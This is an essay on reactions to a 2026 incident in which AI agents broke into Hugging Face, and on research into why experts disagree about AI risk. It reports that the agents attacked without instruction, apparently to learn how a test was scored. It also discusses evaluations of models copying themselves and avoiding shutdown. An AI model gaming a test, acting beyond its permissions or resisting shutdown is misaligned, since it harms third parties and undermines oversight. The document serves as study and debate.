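Marcus doubts the industry's claims about its models and also wants to regulate them strictly. These positions conflict only if AI has to be highly intelligent before it needs strict rules, and his earlier statements suggest he doesn't think it does. PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus slams White House AI policy as disorganized and weak* reports that in June 2026 he criticized the White House's plan for testing models before release as too weak and voluntary. He also criticized the export controls as panicked, so he didn't favor every restriction. About a year earlier, he and Nathan Hamiel had warned that coding agents built on language models would be a security nightmare. He told PBS that agents are "not actually that smart" and can't be relied on to understand an instruction such as not to steal passwords, which he considers part of what makes them dangerous.

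Marcus's demands did grow. In August he asked for standards and liability. In September he criticized the government for doing nothing after news that OpenAI and other companies were looking into many more incidents (Marcus, 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*). By October 10 he wanted a temporary recall of open-ended agents with internet access, like a recall of cars with defective brakes (Marcus, 2026, *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*).

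He explained that similar incidents at Anthropic had made clear that the current generation of agents could not be trusted. This is a sensible reason for changing his explanation, because if OpenAI's carelessness were the only cause, other companies should have had fewer problems. But the information was not entirely new to him, since the PBS presenter had mentioned incidents at Anthropic and Meta while introducing him in August.

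The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had a more detailed position to defend. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argued that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet rather than a potential superintelligence that resembles a separate species. That September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) discussed why it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses people.

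A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) did offer a middle ground in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, though between different groups, the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They took the break-in seriously enough to write 13,000 words about it, and they called the events "loss-of-control incidents", a term that some sceptics would reject. But they kept their larger theory, presenting the essay as an application of their 2025 view.

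OpenAI had also committed in advance, in the safety policy it updated in April 2025, to halt further development of a model with "critical" abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. These abilities included finding and using unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems without human help. Newton asked in July whether the model behind the break-in qualified, and OpenAI did not answer. By late August it had paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, which is at least in the spirit of the policy.

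The break-in also produced some agreement between the rival camps. An article in the conservative Washington Examiner, *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn't trust AI*, said that "AI doomers" would use the break-in to demand more oversight, and that "they have a point". Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI's testing had been "totally normal". But he expected people to look back on the break-in as a turning point for AI safety, because models had become powerful enough for a failed test to damage real systems.

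Many commentators said people should have expected the break-in. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, thought it exposed a blind spot in AI policy, in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*. Fortune (2026) pointed to years of warnings from AI safety researchers. Horatau thought the model had done exactly what a security engineer would expect. If they had all expected the break-in beforehand, it should have changed their views very little. But it is easy to call an event predictable afterward. Marcus's earlier warning about coding agents is better evidence of foresight than anything people wrote in late July.

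### What these reactions can show

The people quoted here chose to publish their opinions, or journalists chose to quote them. People who felt unsure, or whose views had barely changed, had less reason to write an article and were less likely to get attention for one, so the published reactions may make informed opinion look more divided than it was.

These differences also don't show that anyone's position hardened. To establish that, we would need each person's estimate of the danger before and after the break-in, but these commentators mostly offered arguments and demands. Miotti already wanted a ban, so he could have made the same demand whether the break-in worried him slightly more or much more. Marcus asked for more as the incidents accumulated, but someone following the news with no previous opinion might have done the same.

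The camps polarized only if some people also became *less* worried about AI. The sceptical articles mostly argue that the break-in is evidence of carelessness, not of rogue machines, and someone who believes that should keep roughly the same view of rogue machines as before. Higgins comes closest to sounding less worried, because he thinks the panic did damage, but he could think others overreacted without having become calmer himself.

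The commentators were also responding to each other. Seth answered Patel, Marcus reprinted Seth's reply, and Higgins cited it while attacking Patel's account. Some of the apparent disagreement about the break-in is therefore about its most dramatic retelling.

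## Has evidence or argument moved the experts who disagree about AI risk?

Some experts have recently changed their forecasts of how soon very capable AI will arrive, but argument has done little to narrow disagreement about how dangerous it will be. In the most thorough attempt, people on the two sides debated for eight weeks and finished with estimates about 20 percentage points apart. They struggled to name anything that could happen by 2030 to close much of the gap.

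### Eight weeks of debate

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) estimated risks to humanity. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some critics thought the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, or that too few of the experts could make a good case for worrying about AI.

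The institute answered these critics with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the research in December 2025. Eleven participants were concerned about AI and eleven were sceptical. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested many of them. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists, so the debate was mostly between AI researchers and expert forecasters rather than between two schools of AI research.

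The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Participants argued on a private forum and met one-on-one by video every two weeks. In these meetings, each had to summarize the other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

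| Group | Median before | Median after | Average before | Average after | Estimates raised | Estimates lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0 | 6 |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 5 | 4 |

(The table leaves out a sceptic who raised an estimate only to correct a typing mistake.)

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their average fell, so they moved in no clear direction. The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. That is surprising, because only the sceptics had assigned reading, and they spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned group did.

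The debate may not have caused even this change. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates cited this growing attention as their reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived, which could have come from the debate. There was no control group of similar people who followed the news without debating, so we can't separate the effect of the debate from that of the news. Still, nobody in the concerned group became more worried, which is evidence against the idea that prolonged argument with opponents hardens people's views.

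### What would change their minds?

The participants' other task was to find cruxes. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Nearly all of these would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be in that case. The researchers then calculated what each person's estimate for catastrophe would have to be if the answer was no.

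The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. It was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The calculation for one pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, shows how much the question could reduce disagreement.

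| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely a yes is, so the researchers combine their forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

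*(0.222 × 30.3) + (0.778 × 19.2) = 21.7 points*

So the answer should bring them about one point closer. Rosenberg and colleagues get 1.2 points, or 5.35% of the gap, because their logarithmic measure gives more weight to changes in small probabilities.

A yes would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. The gap would narrow in the more likely case, where evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes a little less worried. Whether it narrows on average depends on whose forecast we use. With Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent reasoner can't expect to become less worried on average. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9.

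The other questions could do even less to bring typical pairs together. The next table gives the rounded median answers to several of them. Each figure is a separate median, so the two risks in each row need not average to the group's overall estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes, if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 25%, 23% | 1% | 1%, 0.1% |
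| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6%, 32% | 3% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28%, 17% | 5% | 1%, 0.02% |
| AI needs 100 times less computing for the same results within one month | 15% | 32%, 23% | 2% | 0.3%, 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20%, 24% | 20% | 0.12%, 0.10% |
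| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25%, 25% | 10% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

An alarming event makes a poor crux if people think it almost certainly won't happen. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold on seeing evidence of the three dangerous abilities, but gave only a 1% chance of such evidence appearing. Other questions are worthless as cruxes because the answer wouldn't change people's estimates. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a sceptic called Eve gives a 15% chance that AI will play a large part in the costliest cyberattacks and that a security breach will kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe is 3% whether or not both happen.

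The questions that mattered most to each group were about whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would respond to superforecasters, and concerned participants to alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend. The question about alignment researchers would be expected to widen the gap, because the concerned group would move a long way and the sceptics wouldn't move at all. Sceptics had almost no room to move on good news, though, because their risk estimates were already close to zero.

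Participants' answers about warning shots also differed between the short and long forecasts. One question asked whether AI would kill people in two separate events, with more deaths in the second. If this happened, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% in ten-minute forecasts. In forecasts that took about an hour, the figure was 17%, lower than if it didn't happen. Perhaps the longer version gave people time to consider how such events might frighten governments into acting. In both versions, the sceptics put the risk higher if the events happened. A disaster could therefore bring the two groups closer together, with the concerned group reassured by the response and the sceptics alarmed by the deaths. However, medians from such small groups are weak evidence for this.

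Even a clear yes to the best crux might not settle the disagreement. One sceptic, James, pointed out that evaluators might find the three abilities in a very weak form, and that finding them would probably make people improve their safeguards. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest more generally that participants may have imagined different events for the same question. Someone who expects dangerous AI might picture a model resisting a powerful government's attempts to shut it down, while a sceptic pictures something that meets the definition only on a technicality. The Hugging Face break-in is an event of this sort. Agents got out and attacked another company, but this doesn't show whether they could have survived a determined attempt to shut them down.

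### Why did the estimates move so little?

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides simply misunderstood each other. They asked participants for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's list of its opponents' arguments was much like the opponents' own list. Both groups' lists of sceptical arguments, for example, included the difficulty of killing every human and the lack of real examples to support the theory. However, people can summarize an argument without appreciating its force, and three of the eleven concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group.

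The weakness of the cruxes shows that different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of the disagreement either. The groups disagreed more about the long run, especially about timing. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in at least 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Many sceptics were quite worried about what AI would do after this century, though not during it. Over the next thousand years, sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy, compared with 40% among concerned participants.

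Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences in outlook that went beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on most continents, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants in the 2022 tournament who expected more danger from engineered diseases also expected more from AI and nuclear weapons, and that the correlation extended to risks that seem unrelated. Part of the apparent disagreement about AI may come from different views of how fragile the world is in general.

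Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether motivated reasoning also played a part. Participants' reliance on their own peers could be a sign of it, since agreeing with colleagues has social rewards. The researchers think it more likely that participants would treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, which is reasonable. Participants also summarized opposing arguments fairly, and no one in the concerned group became more worried, which would be surprising if they strongly wanted to defend their positions. But motives could have affected their starting points. The study doesn't explain why one person compares AI with earlier technologies and another with a new species.

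It is unclear what each side wants to believe. Presumably nobody wants a catastrophe, but someone who has built a career on preventing one may not want to learn that it was never likely. This study was not designed to separate these wishes from prior beliefs.

The small changes are also less strange when compared with other adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one said their beliefs had changed somewhat, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. These are self-reports, and most scientific disputes are easier to test than a forecast for 2100.

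### Disagreements about what hasn't happened yet

In their podcast study, Koçak and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis from a much larger set of arguments, 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews released between 2018 and March 2026. Of these, 209 concerned existential risk, with 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Language models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and classified 82% of the pairs as true contradictions, compared with 26% in the debate about AI and human relationships.

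The basic disagreements about existential risk were mostly about causes and forecasts, and much less often about present facts. Forecasts were the most overrepresented, making up 26% of these disagreements but only 11% of the reasons speakers gave. Values accounted for 11% of the disagreements. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer missing premises and may have missed some conflicts over values. Koçak and colleagues reply that the adversarial collaboration gave people months to uncover such conflicts and still found that the dispute was mostly about forecasts and causes.

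This limits what a single incident can settle, because readers combine its facts with their own views about how more capable systems will behave. The optimist Yann LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulation by other AIs much as spam filters block junk mail. The pessimist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and argues that an existential failure allows no second attempt. If a break-in were followed by better safeguards, someone who agrees with LeCun could see it as another case of countermeasures catching up, while someone who agrees with Yampolskiy could accept every detail and reply that a single failure of the safeguards would be enough for catastrophe.

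An incident can be stronger evidence when it directly tests one of the causal claims. Some optimists on the podcast argued that because AI is designed rather than evolved, it lacks the drives that would lead it to cause great harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not instructed to, and they seem to have done it mainly to learn how a test was scored. This is evidence against the idea that harmful behavior requires humanlike drives, but we can learn little from it about whether society could recover from something much worse.

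### Does scarce evidence leave more room for bias?

Bias is probably especially strong in disputes like this one, because evidence can't correct a biased judgment as soon as it does in easy problems. Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, so people assessing AI risk have to make many loose judgments about which comparison to use, which experts to trust and how much a small piece of evidence should count. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that experts' intuitions are reliable only when their field is regular enough to learn from and gives them practice with quick, clear feedback. Unlike chess players, people predicting the long-term effects of AI have neither that regularity nor that practice.

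Small biases can also compound. Suppose a person favors agreeable evidence by 20% at each of four stages: framing the question, choosing what to read, judging it and remembering it. If these biases multiply, they inflate the odds by a factor of about 2.1 (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2), so someone who should think a claim is 50% likely ends up thinking it is 67% likely. Trusting colleagues who have the same biases would inflate the odds further. These numbers are invented, and overlapping biases wouldn't simply multiply, but the example shows how a modest effect in an experiment could become a large one over years of thinking.

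The choice of framing may matter most. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen for AI to cause a disaster and estimated the chance of one at about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares instead listed things that would all have to go right to prevent a disaster, and put the chance of one above 90%. Someone who gives each of six steps a 60% chance will get about a 5% chance of disaster from the first kind of list and about 95% from the second. Both lists can be made honestly, but someone who has used only one may not notice how much the framing affected the answer.

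Each side can use this argument against the other. A worried researcher can say that people at AI companies want to believe their work is safe, and a sceptic can say that worried researchers have staked their careers and friendships on the danger being real. Both may be right, and the argument gives no way to tell who is more biased. People who apply it only to their opponents are showing the bias it describes. At most, it gives everyone a reason to be less confident. For a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, that means raising the estimate, but for someone at 20% it could mean raising or lowering it.

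*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* argues that specialists in catastrophic risk are more likely to be wrong than superforecasters, because superforecasters who are too optimistic in general find out when their predictions fail, while the specialists may never learn that they are too pessimistic. This is reasonable as a claim about people's general habits, but AI results since then have gone against the superforecasters. In 2022 they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that, according to a September 2025 follow-up, both groups had badly underestimated progress, and superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that then occurred.

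### Forecasts that did move

Feedback of this kind does seem to change minds about how fast AI is improving. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly forecasts when AI will reach certain levels of ability, such as the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this level from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. The group had lengthened its forecasts in 2025, so it doesn't treat every development as a reason to expect AI sooner. In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the forecasts only slightly, but the forecasters felt somewhat more confident because they had better evidence and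 models.

They changed their minds much more in November. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reported that all its authors now expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

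These revisions are better evidence of changed minds than most reactions to the Hugging Face break-in, because the forecasters had published their earlier dates. They also show that people can abandon a public position when the evidence bears closely on what they predicted. But the forecasters are not representative of the experts. Their reputations depend partly on updating, and the AI Futures Project's authors work together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. The project had also been warning about advanced AI for some time, so a shorter forecast didn't require its authors to side with their critics.

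### Did views on danger move too?

People can change their forecasts of when AI will arrive without changing their estimates of how dangerous it will be. The two groups in the 2023 study agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. Progress in many specific abilities also made little difference to their estimates. They gave AI only a 10% to 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and by late 2026 it had solved several famous ones. Neither group had expected such a success to change its view of the danger much, and the median concerned participant had expected to become slightly less worried.

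Other signs of fast progress would matter more. If AI became 100 times more efficient within a month, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.3%, compared with 0.1% if it didn't. The median concerned participant would put it at 32%, compared with 23%. Both would become more worried, which is close to parallel updating, but the gap between them would be about 32 points instead of 23.

Timing should matter most to sceptics who are optimistic mainly because they think 2100 is too soon. James said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd century or later. If he came to expect developments within a few years that he had thought were a hundred years away, he would have to raise his estimate a lot to be consistent with his own reasoning. Sceptics who think people will keep control of even very capable AI don't have this reason to raise their estimate.

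Views on how dangerous AI is can move in the opposite direction to views on how fast it is advancing. In spring 2023 GPT-4 had just shown how capable AI was becoming, yet over the following weeks the concerned group's median risk estimate fell from 25% to 20%, partly because governments seemed to be taking notice. It is harder to say how far the sceptics have moved since then, but one of the study's questions will test this. In 2030 the institute can check whether the 2022 tournament superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI has risen from about 0.4% to 5%.

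## What kinds of evidence and procedure bring opposed readers closer?

Evidence often changes opposed readers' views without bringing them closer together. In the large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, both sides mostly shifted in the direction the evidence supported, and the gap between them changed fairly little. So a remedy can reduce biased reading and still leave people as far apart as before.

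A remedy narrows the gap only if it makes one side move further than the other or makes the two sides move toward each other. Researchers can move the two sides toward each other by giving each a text that argues against its own view, but this helps less when everyone is reading the same report about a model that used a stolen password.

### Asking people to read differently

Asking people to be fair seems to achieve very little. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) used mixed evidence on capital punishment, like that in the 1979 experiment, to compare this request with a more specific instruction. They told some students to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the study the same grade if it had reached the opposite result. A third group received no special instructions.

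The students who tried to be fair judged the studies about as unevenly as those with no instructions, and also reported moving apart. Those who considered the opposite judged the studies more evenly and did not report moving apart. Considering the opposite also worked better in a second experiment, on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality. The two experiments together had only 150 participants.

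The difference makes sense, because people who grade a study unevenly usually think they are already being fair, and considering the opposite gives them something to check. However, the students reported their own changes of view, and studies that measure views directly find little polarization after people read evidence like this. The evidence that considering the opposite makes people grade studies more evenly is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces polarization.

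Later work on other biases mostly supports the technique. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. Experts who listed reasons the number might be wrong were less affected by it. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in 2002 that asking for too many reasons can backfire. People who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently found this hard, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome had been inevitable.

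Readers could easily try this on AI evidence. Someone reassured by a monitor that stopped a model could ask what they would have concluded if the monitor had failed to stop it. If they would have said that one failure proves nothing, one success shouldn't reassure them much either. The exercise is harder with an incident than with a study, because an incident has many details that could have been different and readers may choose a convenient one to reverse.

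Another approach is based on the idea that people resist evidence because a belief has become part of their identity. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, predicted that people would give up such a belief more easily after thinking about something else they valued in themselves. They recruited 47 strong proponents and 25 strong opponents of capital punishment. Some wrote about occasions when their most valued trait, such as a sense of humor, had made them feel good about themselves. The others listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. Everyone then read a four-page report attacking their view.

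Students who had written about a trait they valued found the report more persuasive, and a second experiment had the same result. This effect would bring the two sides closer, but only because proponents and opponents had read opposite reports. The third experiment was more like an AI incident because people on both sides of the abortion debate judged the same exchange of arguments. Those who had first affirmed another part of their identity were more critical of the debater on their own side and less confident in their own views.

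Self-affirmation has not proved reliable in politics. In 2022 Lyons and colleagues brought together studies by several research teams, which had tested different versions of it on policy attitudes, factual beliefs and hostility between parties and consistently found little effect. It might still help someone who has built a career on one view of AI, but there is little reason to expect a short writing exercise to change how most people read an incident report.

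Paying people to be accurate has better support. In 2023, Rathje and colleagues reported four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged whether political headlines were true. Small payments for correct answers reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to believe true news that suited the other party. In one condition, the researchers instead paid participants to identify headlines their political allies would like, which made participants less accurate. People who comment on AI incidents for a sympathetic audience may have a similar incentive.

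Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that small payments for correct answers cut the differences between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions by more than half. Paying participants to admit when they didn't know cut the differences further. Some of the original gap was probably not a difference in belief, since many participants had apparently been answering to support their party. Peterson and Iyengar later found that large differences remained even when people had money at stake, so party support doesn't explain the whole gap.

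Paying for accuracy also requires a question whose answer can be checked. An organizer could pay AI researchers for accurate forecasts of how many incidents a company will disclose next year, but not for the right answer about human extinction by 2100. But the short-term questions might not matter to the larger dispute, which was the difficulty in the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

### Who delivers the message

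People often learn what their own side thinks about a policy before they learn what the policy is. Cohen, in *Party Over Policy* (2003), tested how much this matters by having liberal and conservative students read about an invented welfare program. One version gave a family with one child almost $800 a month, along with food stamps, full medical insurance and college tuition. The other gave $250 a month, with a lifetime limit of 18 months. Students also read either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans backed the program, or the reverse.

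The table shows how strongly students supported the program on a scale from 1 to 7, with the generous and strict versions combined.

| | Democrats back the program | Republicans back the program |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal students | 5.46 | 3.15 |
| Conservative students | 2.69 | 5.49 |

The content of the program had no direct effect on either group. Liberals supported a harsh program if Democrats did, and conservatives supported a lavish one if Republicans did. The students denied that the parties' positions had influenced them. They rated the details of the program as an important reason for their opinion (5.71 out of 7) and the views of a typical Democrat or Republican as a minor one (3.25).

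Few later experiments have found party endorsements so overwhelming. In 2023 Tappin, Berinsky and Rand showed 4,531 Americans arguments on 24 policy issues, sometimes with the contrary position of Donald Trump or Joe Biden. The leader's position often influenced members of his party more than the arguments did, but the arguments were about as persuasive with it as without it. People seemed to treat the two as separate pieces of information.

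Cohen expected a group's endorsement to matter most when the facts are ambiguous and the group has a recognized interest in the issue. The facts about AI incidents are already ambiguous, and the parties could come to have a recognized interest if they take opposite sides on AI. Opposed readers might then learn the same things from an incident report while their leaders push them apart. An endorsement from one party can raise total support for a proposal, but it is a poor way to narrow disagreement. A joint statement from both parties avoids this problem, although Cohen did not test one in this experiment.

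Unexpectedly, he found that students liked a policy better when its backers seemed to be going against their usual views. When Republicans were the backers, the generous version scored 4.94 and the strict one 3.70. When Democrats were the backers, the strict version scored 4.59 and the generous one 3.88, though this difference could more easily be due to chance. Perhaps students preferred moderates or trusted politicians who didn't seem to be following their usual bias more.

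A 2010 experiment by Kahan, Cohen and colleagues tested messengers more directly. More than 1,500 Americans read arguments for and against vaccinating girls against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. The researchers attributed the arguments to invented experts whose photographs and book titles suggested their values. Readers with different values disagreed more about the vaccine's risks when each expert took the side people would expect. The disagreement shrank when the experts swapped sides, so that readers saw someone who seemed to share their values making the unexpected argument. In 2018, Benegal and Scruggs found a similar effect on climate change, where Republican politicians who accepted the scientific consensus were the most persuasive messengers.

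For AI, an unexpected messenger might be a campaigner for a treaty who says an alarming incident was harmless, or an opponent of regulation who says it was serious. The listener has to believe that the messenger is going against their own interests, which makes company executives a harder case. When an executive warns that a model is dangerous, a worried listener may take this as an admission against the company's interests, while a sceptic may take it as an advertisement for how powerful the model is.

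### A threatening conclusion with a welcome remedy

People sometimes resist a finding because of what they think it will lead to. In 2015, Kahan and another team tested this with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. Some participants first read that scientists were calling for stricter limits on carbon dioxide emissions, while others read that scientists wanted research into geoengineering, meaning large-scale technology to counteract global warming. Everyone then judged the same evidence about climate change.

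People who favor free enterprise and established authority tend to dislike emission limits, but geoengineering suggests a role for industry and human ingenuity. Participants who had read about geoengineering were less divided by these values over whether the climate evidence was valid than participants who had read about emission limits. The geoengineering group was also slightly more concerned about climate change than a control group, which is evidence against the worry that hearing about a technological solution makes people complacent.

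This mainly shows a reduction in biased assimilation, since judging a study as valid is not the same as changing one's mind. A 2014 study by Campbell and Kay measured agreement with a prediction about rising temperatures. About 55% of Republicans agreed after reading about free-market solutions, compared with 22% after reading about government regulation. Democrats' answers barely depended on the solution, so presenting free-market solutions narrowed the gap between the parties.

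These results suggest that investigators should publish the facts of an AI incident separately from any call for a treaty. Someone who fears a powerful international regulator has an extra reason to look for flaws in the facts if accepting them seems to mean accepting the regulator. The same reader may find the danger easier to acknowledge if the report also describes better sandboxes for test systems, or open security tools. The drawback for supporters of binding limits is that a reader who accepts the danger because better sandboxes could solve it has not been persuaded to support limits. Presenting sandboxes as the solution would also be misleading if they aren't enough.

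### Conversations with AI systems

A chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons for holding a view, which an article written for a general audience cannot do. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had chosen by about 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. This is a large effect for an experiment of this kind.

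The effect is weaker when people think the chatbot is biased toward the opposing party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a question on which they disagreed with most academic economists, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful. Before the conversation, some participants saw a warning that ChatGPT had learned from material skewed toward the opposing party. A stronger version of the warning added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

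| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception, on a 0–4 scale | People who fully reversed their view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 34.4% |
| Strong warning of bias toward the other party | 0.86 | 22.1% |

The strong warning reduced persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error of about 12 points, and the lighter version by 23%. A message that said only that language models have biases that companies try to correct reduced persuasion less. The effects did not clearly differ between Democrats and Republicans.

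People who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more, rather than losing interest. DiGiuseppe and Robison see this as closest to motivated reasoning, in which the warning makes people defend their side. Ordinary distrust could also explain it, since people who learn that a source is skewed have good reason to question it. The warned participants still moved a long way toward the economists' view. But all the groups had a conversation, so some of the change from before to after may reflect what people thought the researchers wanted to hear.

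Conversations with a chatbot can narrow the gap between opposed readers when one side is wrong by some accepted standard, because the chatbot has more room to move that side. The dispute over AI risk has no such standard. Somebody would have to choose what the chatbot argues for, and the most capable chatbots belong to companies with an interest in the answer. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested political bias, so we can still only guess at the effect of suspected commercial bias.

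Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is another reason to be careful with persuasive AI, since an AI that greatly changed every reader's view could be leading them toward a mistake.

Having two AI systems argue with each other removes the need to choose a side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One defended a true statement and the other a false one, with three short turns each. People chose which statement they believed before and after reading the debate, and the share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When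 a single AI argued for one statement and answered the person's questions, the share hardly changed (51.3% to 48.8%).

No group in the study answered twice without help. When accuracy on a two-way choice starts below 50%, it rises toward 50% if some people change their answers at random, so part of the gain may not have come from the arguments. The group with a single AI started near 50%, so it could not have gained much this way. Still, combining several people's answers in a weighted vote after a debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which is harder to attribute to guessing.

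Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily bring greater agreement. If everyone had been judging a single question with two possible answers, the share choosing the correct one would have risen from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. The correct answer would have become the majority view, but people would have been about as divided as before. In a dispute like the one over AI risk, where nobody can check the answer, an observer would see the division but couldn't tell that accuracy had improved.

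### Settling the test before the result

Readers can't judge a study by its result if they must judge it before the result exists. In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and method before the study is done, and agrees to publish it whatever the result. In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Journals and authors had evidently been filtering out unwelcome results, although researchers may also choose registered reports for their riskier ideas.

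This is good evidence that early review changes what gets published. It is little help in judging whether opposed readers then agree, because the researchers compared papers, not readers' beliefs. The case for blind review in a dispute over AI rests more on experiments like Mahoney's, in which experts rated the same method higher when it produced the result they wanted. If supporters and opponents of limits approved a test of a company's monitor before anyone ran it, neither side could credibly call the method worthless after seeing a result they disliked.

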